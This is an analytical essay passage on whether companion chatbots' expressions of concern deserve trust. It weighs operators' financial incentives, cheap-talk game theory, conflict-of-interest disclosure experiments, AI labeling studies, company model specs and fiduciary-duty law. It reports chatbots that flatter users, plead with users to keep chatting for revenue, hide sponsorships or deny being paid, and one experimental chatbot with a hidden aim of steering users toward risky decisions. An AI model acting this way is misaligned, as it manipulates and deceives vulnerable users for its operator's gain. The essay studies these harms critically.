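Hardin and Baier can agree about what an operator will do and still disagree about whether its users should trust it. On Hardin's view, shared stakes can be a sufficient basis for trust, while on Baier's they support only reliance. Reliance is enough for many purposes. Airline passengers, for example, don't need the airline's goodwill. But "I'm worried about you" implies goodwill, so an operator that serves its users purely out of self-interest provides less than its chatbot's words suggest.

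### When the customer can't easily leave

Hardin's argument works only if the customer might leave. We can put it as a condition for when an operator does better by treating a user well:

q × V > g

Here g is what the operator would gain by exploiting her, V is the value of her future fees, and q is the chance that exploitation would drive her away. Suppose keeping her up and selling her an upgrade would bring in $10, and her future fees are worth $200, as in the earlier example of a flat subscription. The operator should treat her well if exploiting her has more than a 5% chance of driving her away.

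Someone with friends to call and two rival apps on her phone might leave one time in five when a chatbot treats her badly. That would cost the operator $40 on average, so exploiting her doesn't pay. Someone with nobody else to talk to might leave one time in fifty, which would cost only $4. The operator's interest in repeat business therefore protects her least, though she has the most to lose. She may also not notice that the chatbot is treating her badly, since people return for comfort whether or not it does them lasting good.

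First of the Month's *Absolute power can be a terrible weakness* applies the same reasoning to tyrants. Someone with absolute power can break any promise without penalty, so he has no incentive to keep one and others have no reason to believe him. A chatbot's operator has far less power, because its users can delete the app. But deleting it is harder for people like some in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, who enjoyed the chatbot less over time but grew sadder about stopping.

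Dependent people may also be too ready to trust. In *Power Decreases Trust in Social Exchange*, Schilke, Reimann and Cook (2015) ran experiments that varied how much people depended on an exchange partner. They found that having less power made people more trusting. If the same holds for chatbots, which these experiments did not test, the users with the least protection would also be the least suspicious.

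The presence of other users gives lonely users some protection. If every user gets the same chatbot, an operator that exploited the lonely would also drive away people who can easily leave. That protection fails once the chatbot can tell the two groups apart, as the one in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to do. An operator's interests can therefore match those of its users on average but conflict with those of a few.

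The arrangement version is meant to close this gap. In the example, exploiting the isolated user earns $10 and risks $4, so the penalty would have to cost the operator more than $6 on average. If the rule caught one case in a hundred, each penalty would have to exceed $600. Companies can also restrict their own future choices, which economists call making credible commitments. *Cooperation Without Trust?*, by Cook, Hardin and Levi, examines how people use devices like these to cooperate when they cannot rely on trust.

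Baier identifies a weakness in relying on penalties alone. In her example, a husband trusts his wife to care for his children, then concludes that she does her duties only because she fears punishment. He is now relying on a threat rather than trusting her, and if he is sensible, he will leave her almost no discretion. A company that behaves well only because it fears lawsuits should likewise get little discretion. But concern that goes beyond a fixed message like the one in case D requires a lot of discretion.

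### How much costless words can convey

Suppose an operator shares some but not all of the woman's interests. A well-known economic model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), shows how much she could learn from what it says. In the model, a sender knows something and a receiver has to act on what the sender tells her. Economists call the messages cheap talk because they are free to send. When the two want different things, the sender reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

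The application to chatbots here is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let t be the danger the woman is in, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The operator's system can judge t and she can't. She chooses a response, a, which is how much of the app's help she takes, from none (0) to everything it offers (1). The right response for her equals the danger, but the operator wants her to take more than that by an amount b. The further the response is from what each of them wants, the worse they do:

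her loss = (a − t)²

operator's loss = (a − t − b)²

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) uses the same payoffs. An exact report of the danger would not work. If the user believed it, the operator would report t + b instead of t. The user knows b, so she would subtract it, and the operator would then exaggerate more. Rough categories can still work, because the operator could exaggerate only by moving up a whole category, and the user might then respond even more strongly than the operator wants.

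Suppose there are N messages, which divide the scale at the points t₁, t₂ and so on. When she hears a message, her best response is the middle of its interval. At each dividing point the operator must be indifferent between the messages on either side, so the response it wants there, tᵢ + b, must lie halfway between the two she would give. Rearranging this gives:

(tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ) = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is 4b wider than the one below it. If the lowest has width d, the widths add up to the whole scale when:

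N × d + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since d must be positive, N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1. The largest N that satisfies this is the number of messages she can usefully tell apart.

| Operator's bias (b) | Most messages possible | Where the scale divides | Her typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 1 | nowhere | 0.29 |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared gap between her response and the danger. At a bias of 0.1, the chatbot can in effect tell her either that she seems fine or that it is worried. "I'm worried about you" then means that the danger is above 0.3, and her best response is 0.65. At a bias of 0.25, an expression of worry gives her no information about the danger, and her best response is 0.5 whatever the chatbot writes.

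Stakes therefore don't have to match exactly for concern to be informative. An operator with a small bias can still give a useful warning, though a less precise one than a friend could. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, no message can help if the two sides' interests are directly opposed, but messages stop being informative well before that point. Even a small bias doesn't guarantee an informative message. Dean (2017) points out in *Cheap Talk* that there is always a possible outcome in which the sender's message is meaningless and the receiver ignores it.

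The direction of the bias also matters. Dean works through the case where the receiver wants more than the sender does, which might describe an operator that charges a flat fee and would like expensive conversations to end. With a disagreement of 0.1, his formula gives a dividing point of 0.7 instead of 0.3. An expression of worry from such a company means the danger is above 0.7, so it should alarm the user more than the same words from a company that profits when she is alarmed.

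The company also loses when users discount its words. At a bias of 0.1, its average loss is about 0.041 with the two messages in the table. If it could bind itself to report the danger exactly, and the user believed it, its loss would fall to 0.010. She would do better too, because her response would always be right. So a slightly biased company could gain from an arrangement that forced it to be honest, provided its users knew about it.

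All this assumes that the woman knows b, and most users don't. If she thinks the chatbot has no bias, she will believe its reports, and the operator can get exactly the response it wants by overstating the danger by b. The model also assumes a sender who chooses each message to suit itself, whereas a company's goals affect a chatbot's words indirectly, through training and instructions. The model is more useful for explaining why a conflict of interest makes words less informative than for estimating how informative any real chatbot is.

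### Advice that costs the company something

Saying "I'm worried about you" costs a chatbot's operator almost nothing, but the request that follows may reduce its revenue. In case A, the chatbot sends the woman to a friend, so an operator that sells advertisements or charges by the message loses the revenue she would have brought in that night, while in case B it loses nothing. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik 2003) extends Crawford and Sobel's model by adding a second kind of message that carries a penalty for misreporting. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik 2005) builds on work by Austen-Smith and Banks on how a sender can sometimes convey more by also giving up money.

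Suppose an operator that cares about its users has an 80% chance of telling a sleepless woman to log off and a 20% chance of asking her to stay. For an indifferent operator that charges by the message, the chances are 10% and 90%. If she starts out thinking the two kinds of operator are equally likely, being told to log off should raise her confidence that this one cares from 50% to 89%. Being asked to stay should lower it to 18%.

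Case A is weaker evidence if the operator charges a flat fee, because the operator uses less computing when she leaves. If an indifferent flat-fee operator would send her away 60% of the time, the same reply raises her confidence only to 57%. She needs to know how the company makes its money to tell which figure to use.

A sacrifice also proves little if the company expects to profit from it. With the earlier invented figures, an operator that cares only about money would give up 60 cents of advertising income if sending her to bed brought in $4 in future renewals. She still gets good advice that night, but she has learned little about what the company will do when good advice is unprofitable.

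Larger sacrifices are harder to explain this way. Character.AI made one when it ended open-ended chats for users under 18, but it was also facing lawsuits, so it may have acted out of fear as much as care. Users also don't see most sacrifices. For example, a company might privately reject a clingier version of its chatbot that would have earned it millions.

### Strangers, casinos and honest mistakes

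Even a well-meaning company can share some of a user's interests and not others, which makes the shared-stakes condition hard to apply as a requirement for legitimacy that a company either meets or fails. An operator that charges a flat fee may want the woman to stay healthy enough to subscribe for years, and also want tonight's conversation to be short. It shares her interest in sleep but not her interest in a long talk if she needs one. Baier allows that trust can be rational even if we suspect the other person of having conflicting motives, as long as we are confident that those motives will not prevail. That confidence is a matter of degree and can change from one request to the next.

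Stakes can also align for bad reasons. A casino host might urge a gambler to get some sleep because a rested gambler will lose more money tomorrow. Both gain from the sleep, but nobody should take the advice as a sign of care. In her Tanner Lectures, Baier observes that the members of a death squad may trust one another with good reason. Their interests coincide, yet decent people will still want to destroy that trust. Similarly, a chatbot might encourage a tired user to keep running a romance scam while its owner takes a share of the proceeds. The owner and the user would gain or lose together, but that would not make the encouragement legitimate.

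A stranger who warns you that the ice is thin loses nothing if you fall in, yet nobody would dismiss his warning for that reason. Baier similarly notes that you have reason to be grateful to a stranger in a library who shoves you out of the way of toppling books. In some roles, such as a referee's, we even insist that people have no stake in the outcome.

A defender of the condition could reply that the stranger has no reason to mislead you, whereas the company may have one. That seems right, but it changes the condition from sharing your stakes to not having opposed ones, and the stranger and the referee both meet the new condition.

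The original condition fits appeals for a common sacrifice much better. A colleague who begs you to join a strike shows that she thinks the cause is worth it if she will lose pay too. Soldiers can object that an officer who orders a charge from a safe distance isn't sharing the risk. But the chatbot in case A is asking the woman to sleep for her own sake, not to give something up for a shared cause, so the request is fair even if nobody else does the same.

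Sharing a user's stakes also doesn't make a company competent. Baier describes trust as reliance on other people's competence as well as their willingness to look after what we care about. In her example, someone grabs you from behind among the library shelves and explains, with apparent sincerity, that she did it to teach you to be careful. The person's goodwill doesn't make this acceptable. An operator could lose $1,000 every time a user had a bad night and still build a chatbot that told the user to sleep at 8:30 in the morning. The operator would have a strong incentive to correct the fault, but would have to discover it first.

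### A requirement or a guide?

Requiring shared stakes is therefore a poor test of whether concern is legitimate, since it would rule out the stranger on the ice but not the casino host. Shared stakes work better as a guide to how far to trust an expression of concern. Trust can vary by degree, which makes the same examples less of a problem. The stranger deserves a good deal of trust because he has no conflicting interest. The host deserves some trust about tonight's sleep but none about whether to gamble tomorrow.

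Baier offers a better candidate for the requirement. She tentatively proposes that a trust relationship is morally sound only if it could survive each side knowing what the other relies on to keep it going. The relationship is unsound to the extent that either side relies on something in the other, such as fear or gullibility, that this knowledge would weaken. Love and professional pride usually survive the knowledge that someone relies on them.

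An operator that expects the woman to renew because the advice was good could tell her so without losing her, but if it relies on her being too polite to leave a chatbot that sounds worried, telling her would make her more likely to leave. The curiosity hook in De Freitas's work seems to fail in the same way, since it was less effective when people perceived manipulative intent. Under this test, a company can profit and does not have to suffer when its users do. The test also explains what is wrong with the plea in case B without settling what the chatbot feels.

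Baier acknowledges the test's limits. It examines two parties at a time, so it would need extending to cover an advertiser or a developer as well as the operator. It is hard to apply to brief encounters, such as a single exchange at 1 a.m. with an app the woman has never used before. Baier also warns that some healthy trust may not survive inspection, and suggests using the test mainly where there is already some distrust, and there is plenty of distrust toward AI companies. She does not object to every use of fear. She thinks some fear has to play a part in trusting our fellow citizens not to commit crimes, so a company's fear of penalties need not make its users' trust corrupt.

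How much the woman needs to trust a reply also depends on what she would have to do to follow it. In case A she needs very little trust, because she can see for herself that days without sleep are dangerous, and the reply refers her to someone who knows her. In case D she can check that the crisis line is real by ringing it. In case C she has to take the operator's word that the product works, which she should do only if she has some reason to think the operator would lose by misleading her. In case B she is relying on the chatbot for the rest of the night. To judge that risk, she would need to know roughly how the company makes its money and what it gains when she stays, and the worried message includes neither.

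## Does telling users about the company's interest help?

An operator could disclose the company's interest beside the chatbot's message. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy for managing conflicts of interest includes disclosure. Disclosure costs little and lets the business carry on much as before.

For a chatbot, disclosure can mean three things. An AI label tells the user that she is talking to a machine. A sponsorship label marks a paid message. A disclosure of interest would explain what the company gains if she follows the message, for example that it earns more if she stays. Most rules require only an AI label or a sponsorship label. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Act and California's BOT Act, for instance, require AI systems to identify themselves.

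An AI label would apply to all four replies to the sleepless woman, so it can't help her choose between them. A sponsorship label would appear only on the sponsored version of case C. In case B, where the chatbot asks her to stay, an operator could follow both kinds of labeling rule without ever mentioning that it charges by the message.

### Advisers who disclose a conflict

Most of what we know about disclosures of interest comes from experiments on human advisers. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known one, and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. In the experiment, 147 students played a game about jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Guessers first read an adviser's written suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and guessed its value.

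Guessers always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, but others earned more when it was too high. In one of the groups with this conflict of interest, guessers saw a line in large bold type under the suggestion stating how the adviser earned money.

| Average | Adviser gains from accurate guesses | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
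|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure roughly doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice somewhat more, but the gap between suggestion and guess grew by less than $2.50, while the suggestions rose by $4. Their guesses ended up further from the truth, and they earned less, though the difference in earnings fell just short of statistical significance. Their average guess of $18.14 was close to the jars' average value of $18.16 by luck, because people tended to undervalue the jars and the inflated advice raised their guesses.

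A second experiment avoided this problem by using four Pittsburgh houses, which people could value more accurately. It had 261 participants, and each guesser kept the same adviser throughout, so advisers had reason to protect their reputations. The houses had sold for $175,000 to about $200,000. On average, advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,000, and those who had to write out their conflict by hand suggested $255,000. Guessers discounted the advice significantly this time, but Cain reports that disclosure affected earnings in much the same way.

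Cain and his co-authors offer two explanations for the worse advice. An adviser who expects people to discount what he says may exaggerate to make up for it. He may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect they call moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined both explanations in further experiments.

Either effect could occur in a company that runs a chatbot, though the experiments involved individual advisers. A product team might approve a clingier message once a notice has warned users about it. Exaggeration can also happen without anyone intending it. If an operator adds a disclosure and keeps testing which wording brings the most people back, it will tend to select wording that overcomes the disclosure.

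The guessers' mistake is also hard to correct, because people struggle to set aside a suggestion even when they know it is unreliable. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as how many people live in the United States, after showing them a figure 50% too high or too low. They warned some students that the figure came from someone trying to push their answers up, or down. The warnings made no significant difference. People seem to correct too little for a bias they know about, whereas the receiver in the cheap-talk model corrects for it exactly. A tired woman may find it no easier to set aside the thought that a chatbot is worried about her.

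### When a disclosure sounds like a request

Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and put most of them in pairs in which one person, the adviser, had a conflict of interest. The other person chose between two dice with different prizes. Nearly everyone in a pilot test preferred die A, but the adviser earned a roll only if the chooser took die B.

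When advisers kept quiet about their own interest, 42% of choosers took die B, the worse one. When advisers had to disclose it on the form they gave choosers, 76% did. The choosers could see all the prizes, so they weren't confused about which die was better. After a disclosure, they trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but felt more uncomfortable about refusing. With better prizes on offer, disclosure still raised the share who took the worse die, from 30% to 75%.

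Sah and her co-authors call this the panhandler effect, because the disclosure works like a beggar's request that people would have crossed the street to avoid. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain later described another source of pressure in *Insinuation Anxiety* (2018). In three medical scenarios and a field experiment with money at stake, they found that people worry that rejecting advice after a disclosure will look like accusing the adviser of dishonesty.

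The pressure was weaker when the disclosure didn't come from the adviser. In a third experiment with the dice, 75% of choosers took the worse die when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, compared with 53% when they read about it in a private note in their instructions. Letting people decide in private or change their minds later also reduced the pressure.

A user can feel social pressure from a chatbot even when she is alone with it. Many of the people who stayed with De Freitas's chatbot after saying goodbye were trying not to be rude to it. If the chatbot in case B added "my company earns more if you stay", the user might take that as another reason to stay. A disclosure of the company's interest should therefore come from somewhere other than the chatbot, such as a notice from the app.

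Some experiments on human advisers are more encouraging. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge evidence that feedback, sanctions and professional norms can reduce the harm. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor with a conflict of interest often believes her own advice, and a product manager may too.

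Competition might also keep advisers honest. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used the coin-jar task again, with advisers who had to think about their reputations. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Competition is less help to isolated users, who find it hardest to leave.

### Labels on chatbots

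Labels telling users that a chatbot is AI have done worst in tests. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. Some saw no label, and others saw a banner throughout the conversation. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on anything the team measured.

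Two fuller banners warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and one added that this could harm their relationships and wellbeing. Both lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their willingness to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people remained just as convinced that they were right, felt just as understood and cared for, and were no more willing to repair the conflict. The banners were about flattery and did not mention money, but the result still gives reason to doubt that reading a notice will stop people from being affected by a warm message.

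Many people miss sponsorship labels, which is a more basic problem. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that advertised products in its replies, choosing them partly based on a profile it inferred from the user's messages. They assigned 179 people to a version without advertisements, one with unlabelled advertisements, or one with a blue "Sponsored" link under each reply that contained an advertisement. The link opened an explanation of why the user was seeing that product.

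About half of the people whose chatbot labelled its advertisements didn't notice the label, and only three or four clicked on it. People who used the GPT-4o version with unlabelled advertisements rated it more credible and helpful than the version without advertisements, perhaps because some mistook the product links for references. Those who had the label trusted the chatbot less and found it more intrusive.

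Many people questioned the chatbot instead of clicking. Roughly 18 asked about the advertising, and most of them wanted it removed. One participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. Tang and colleagues suggest building explanations and controls into the conversation, which fits how people behaved. But that approach would require the chatbot to answer truthfully, and other models have failed to mention a sponsor when recommending its product.

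*When AI advertises*, a 2026 experiment by Qin, Lin and Zhang cited by Ji and colleagues, found that labelling a product as advertising lowered trust in the AI when users had explicitly asked for such a product. The label made the AI seem less neutral. This loss of trust is helpful if the recommendation was biased, but harmful if the product was the right one. Either way, if clear labels lower trust in a company, it has a reason to make them easy to miss.

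The most promising result comes from a more demanding kind of disclosure. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on subjects such as managing money. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful aim, such as steering them towards risky decisions. After its third reply, about half of them saw a notice warning that the chatbot might be manipulative. From then on, the interface tagged manipulative replies, which these users could open to see the suspect words, the name of the tactic and the incentive behind it.

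On a 100-point scale, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without these disclosures and 3.3 points with them, a 78% reduction. Perhaps the disclosures worked better than a banner because they pointed to particular words as people read them. They also covered tactic and incentive together, so the experiment can't show how much the incentive contributed. Most people still didn't challenge the chatbot's motives, which came up in fewer than one in twenty of their messages.

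Smith and colleagues could name each tactic accurately because they had the chatbot plan its tactics before writing and took the labels from the plan. When they tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two researchers agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model hardly agreed with them. Outsiders would therefore struggle to add such labels to a commercial chatbot without the company's help. Even the company may not know the right label if a plea came from training and nobody wrote it down as a tactic.

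Participants in these chatbot experiments were never told that a company profits when they feel cared for and keep using its product. Smith and colleagues came closest, but their chatbot was pursuing harmful aims, and a user might react quite differently to learning that a kind message also helps the company keep subscribers.

### What to put beside "I'm worried about you"

"We may benefit from your use of this service" would be true of almost every company and therefore useless. The woman needs to know which way the company's interest points tonight. An operator that charges by the message could display this beside the reply in case B:

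"Notice from the app: we earn more if you keep chatting. You can stop now without losing anything."

An operator that charges a flat fee would need a different notice, because it saves money when a user ends a chat but earns money if they renew their subscription.

The earlier invented figures show how much she could learn from this. Suppose she thinks a caring operator and an indifferent one are equally likely, and has no idea whether the company charges by the message or a flat fee. If the chatbot tells her to log off, her confidence that the company cares should rise from 50% to about 70%. If she then learns that the company charges by the message, and so loses money when she leaves, her confidence should rise to 89%. If she instead learns that it charges a flat fee, her confidence should fall to 57%. A company could therefore gain trust by disclosing its interest when its chatbot gives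 advice against that interest.

A fuller notice would also explain why the company chose the wording. An expression of concern would be consistent with the reason "it helped people get to sleep", but not with "more people renewed". If an operator is unwilling to print its real reason, its message probably fails Baier's test.

These calculations are not much use to someone who hasn't slept for days. She would have to see the notice, understand it and then act against a message that seems kind. None of the chatbot studies set out to recruit people in distress, so their results may overstate how well she could do this. Smith and colleagues also gave their participants a short tutorial, which few people would sit through at 1 a.m.

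She also needs something else to rely on. Guessers in the coin experiment who discounted an adviser's suggestion had only their own ten-second look at the jar to go on, and the woman has only her own judgment, which exhaustion has weakened. Robertson's *Biased Advice* replicated and extended the coin experiment, and lists second opinions among the remedies likely to help. In case A, the friend can provide one. A notice in case B would be more useful if it came with a button to call someone she had chosen earlier.

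An operator could also explain its interest when a user signs up, and let her decide then how the chatbot should behave late at night. She might ask it to suggest sleep once and then stop replying until morning. She would choose in private and have time to reconsider, two conditions that reduced the pressure to comply in Sah and colleagues' experiments. She may well forget the explanation by the time she needs it, but the setting would still apply.

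Some messages are better without a notice. If the crisis line number in case D came with a statement that the law requires the company to show it, the user might think it was a formality and not call. The company's commercial interest has little to do with whether calling would help her.

Disclosure helps most with the sponsored sleep product in case C, where much of the wrong is hiding the payment. A user who sees the label knows that a manufacturer paid for the recommendation and can treat it as an advertisement. But the operator still has a conflict of interest and may recommend a poor product. Similarly, a therapist in Ontario who kept a client in treatment that had stopped helping could not put this right by disclosing that she needed the fees.

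In case B, disclosure does not fix the main fault. The plea works by making it awkward to leave, and leaving may feel just as awkward when the user knows who profits. The curiosity hook kept people longest even though they rated it as more manipulative than a plain reply. To remove the pressure to stay, the operator would have to stop sending the plea.

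## What duties and rules could tie expressed concern to the user's interests?

An operator that profits from a plea will probably keep sending it unless the operator has promised not to or someone can force it to stop. The largest developers have made relevant promises, mostly in public documents that describe how they want their models to behave.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

The "No other objectives" rule in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) bars a model from pursuing revenue or upselling for OpenAI or any other provider of language models. In the accompanying example, a user on the free plan who is short of money asks about upgrading, and a good reply compares the plans and points out that the free one may be enough. OpenAI adds that, because of the potential conflict of interest, the model should avoid steering people towards paid plans unless that clearly fits their goals and circumstances.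 ChatGPT would break this rule if it answered the sleepless woman with a pitch for a more expensive plan, as in case C.

OpenAI has made similar promises about engagement. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the rule as a commitment to users' benefit rather than to revenue or to time on the site that does them no good. In its advertising principles, published in January 2026, the company says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

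On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on. A chatbot could do all of this without saying that it is worried.

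Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and in practice, but he regrets that OpenAI removed a section telling the model to love humanity, apparently as a matter of style. For expressions of concern, the loss may not matter much, because testers can check whether a chatbot attends to a user's circumstances but nobody knows how to check whether it loves her. The mention of professional norms is more promising. If OpenAI held ChatGPT to the norms that bind therapists, the chatbot would have to help lonely users need it less. However, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the rules remain defaults, which users and operators can change.

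Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should not encourage engagement or reliance that doesn't serve a person's real interests, and should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to. Operators may restrict what Claude does, but they may not turn it against users, for instance by making it exploit their emotions. On paper, this rules out the plea in case B, no matter who wrote the system prompt.

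In February 2026 Anthropic explained why it would keep advertising out of Claude, using the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. It argued that an assistant without advertising would explore causes such as stress or habits, while one with advertising would also have to consider whether the conversation was a chance to sell something. Anthropic left itself the option of changing this policy but said it would explain why if it did. The pledge also leaves the company's other incentives in place. Anthropic charges operators by usage, so it earns more when a companion app's users find it hard to stop talking.

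Both companies allow their models to consider one corporate interest, which is avoiding legal and reputational harm to the company. The 2025 Spec lists protecting OpenAI from such harm as one of its three goals. Anthropic tells Claude to weigh such harm to Anthropic, but otherwise to give the company's interests no special weight when it advises people. A model that followed either document would not express concern to win a subscription, but it might do so to avoid a lawsuit, which is the motive behind case D.

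OpenAI's ban on upselling has another gap. It protects users from the companies that provide models, but not from the operators (which the Spec calls "developers") that rent them. An operator may tell the model to steer customers towards the operator's products, as a shop does in one of the Spec's examples. In another example, an operator tells a customer-service chatbot to use empathetic language when it refuses refunds, and to keep that instruction secret. The Spec uses this example to illustrate its rule that models should protect confidential instructions. OpenAI's rules therefore allow a company to order warmth for commercial reasons and hide the instruction from the customer.

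OpenAI says it gives operators this freedom because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules on their users will be less competitive. This is the argument from repeat business again, and it is weakest for isolated people, who are the least likely to leave. But OpenAI also says it will not allow anyone, operators included, to use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. Whether that rules out the plea in case B depends on which account of manipulation OpenAI would apply.

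### What an outsider can check

Anyone with an account can compare a chatbot's replies with its developer's promises. Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison, though the design rules they tested are stricter than Anthropic's.

The companies also run their own tests. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports overall compliance with the Spec in the mid-to-high 80s for its later GPT-5 models, and it admitted in October 2026 that its models did not yet fully reflect the new Spec. An overall score is also weak evidence of how well a model follows any one rule, since a model could do very well on average and still plead with people who try to leave.

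OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a benchmark for emotional reliance on ChatGPT. OpenAI says that an update made with advice from more than 170 mental-health experts led to 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of its desired behaviour. The company defined that behaviour and ran the test itself.

Outsiders can reach a different verdict. OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, tested it extensively. The chatbot failed in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026).

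OpenAI also bars the teenagers' version of ChatGPT from suggesting that it has personal feelings for the user, according to Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*. Elgan is right that this restriction shows OpenAI can turn such language off when it wants to. But he is too quick to infer that OpenAI knows the adult version is harmful and keeps it that way for profit, since a company might reasonably leave adults a choice that it denies to a 13-year-old.

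An outsider cannot tell from replies alone which measures the company used to train the model or to choose between versions. OpenAI's written rules already prohibited sycophancy when it released the clingy GPT-4o in April 2025. The pledge about time spent has a similar weakness. A company can keep it and still choose the version that brings the most people back each day, which is the measure that favoured the clingy version. To check the pledge, an outsider would need to see the company's training signals, test results and release decisions.

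### A duty of loyalty

A company can change its promises, so several legal scholars have proposed a duty of loyalty, which would require the company to put the interests of the people it serves before its own.

Jack Balkin set out the best-known version of such a duty in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). Doctors and lawyers learn sensitive things about people who depend on them and cannot easily check their work, so the law forbids them to use what they learn against those people. Balkin argues that some online companies are in a similar position and should owe similar but lighter duties. Users expect such companies to make money from them, so profit alone isn't a betrayal. But the company must not act like a con man, winning people's trust to get something from them and then turning it against them.

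Balkin's theory concerns what a company does with information, so it fits case C, where the operator uses the woman's sleeplessness to time a sale. It fits case B less well, because the plea to stay would work even on someone who had revealed nothing about herself.

In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose a broader duty that also covers product design. A company would have to act in the best interests of the people who expose their data and online experiences to it, to the extent of that exposure. It would owe much more to someone who tells its chatbot at 1 a.m. that she can't sleep than to someone who asks for a recipe, because she has exposed more. This duty suits general assistants well, since it would grow as the conversation turned from a spreadsheet to the user's state of mind.

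Anthony Aguirre and colleagues apply the idea to AI systems in *AI Loyalty* (2020). They call a system loyal to the degree that its makers have designed it to minimise conflicts of interest, disclose those that remain, and put users' interests first. They treat loyalty as something to build in, like privacy, and think it could be a selling point. That would work only if customers could tell a loyal chatbot from one that merely sounds loyal, and a warm tone doesn't help them do so because both kinds can have one.

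### Users and shareholders

Lina Khan and David Pozen argue against the whole approach in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). The directors of an American company already owe a duty of loyalty to the company and its shareholders. If the company earns its money by holding users' attention, what is good for shareholders will regularly be bad for users, and the directors cannot be loyal to both. This conflict would arise every day in the company's main business, unlike the occasional conflicts of interest a doctor faces.

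Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that shareholders have no right to profits from breaking the law. If the law imposed duties towards users, directors would have to pursue profit within those duties, as they do within limits on pollution. Andrew Tuch added in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) that firms managing other people's investments owe duties to their clients while also having shareholders, and courts have not found this impossible.

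The replies seem to succeed as legal arguments, but they are less convincing about what would happen inside the company. Staff with shares or growth targets would still decide what counted as the user's interest. Money would influence even their honest judgments as much as before, and courts would see only a few of the cases.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This weakens Khan and Pozen's objection for these two companies, because their directors may lawfully give up some profit for users' sake. But under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders with a large enough holding, not users, can sue to enforce this balance.

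Khan and Pozen also worry that a vague duty would let companies advertise themselves as trustworthy while keeping the same business model, and would draw attention away from stronger measures such as breaking up dominant firms or restricting how they make money. The best answer is to write specific prohibitions under the general duty. The three commercial cases show roughly what these might be.

In case B, a loyal operator could ask the woman to stay only if staying was likely to be better for her than leaving, as it might be if she was in danger and help was on its way. Keeping people in the chat could not be its reason for choosing the line. Under a strict version of the duty, the company's pricing would also be open to question, because an operator that charges by the message and invites users to confide in it at night has arranged to profit from her staying awake.

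In *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital* (2014), the UK Supreme Court held that an agent who takes a secret commission holds it on trust for the client. If the same rule covered the operator in case C, the manufacturer's payment to promote its sleep product would belong to the woman. A fiduciary can usually avoid this rule by getting the client's informed consent, but someone who hasn't slept for days is in no state to give it. For the operator's own paid plan, OpenAI's standard would be enough, since it allows a recommendation only where the plan clearly suits the user.

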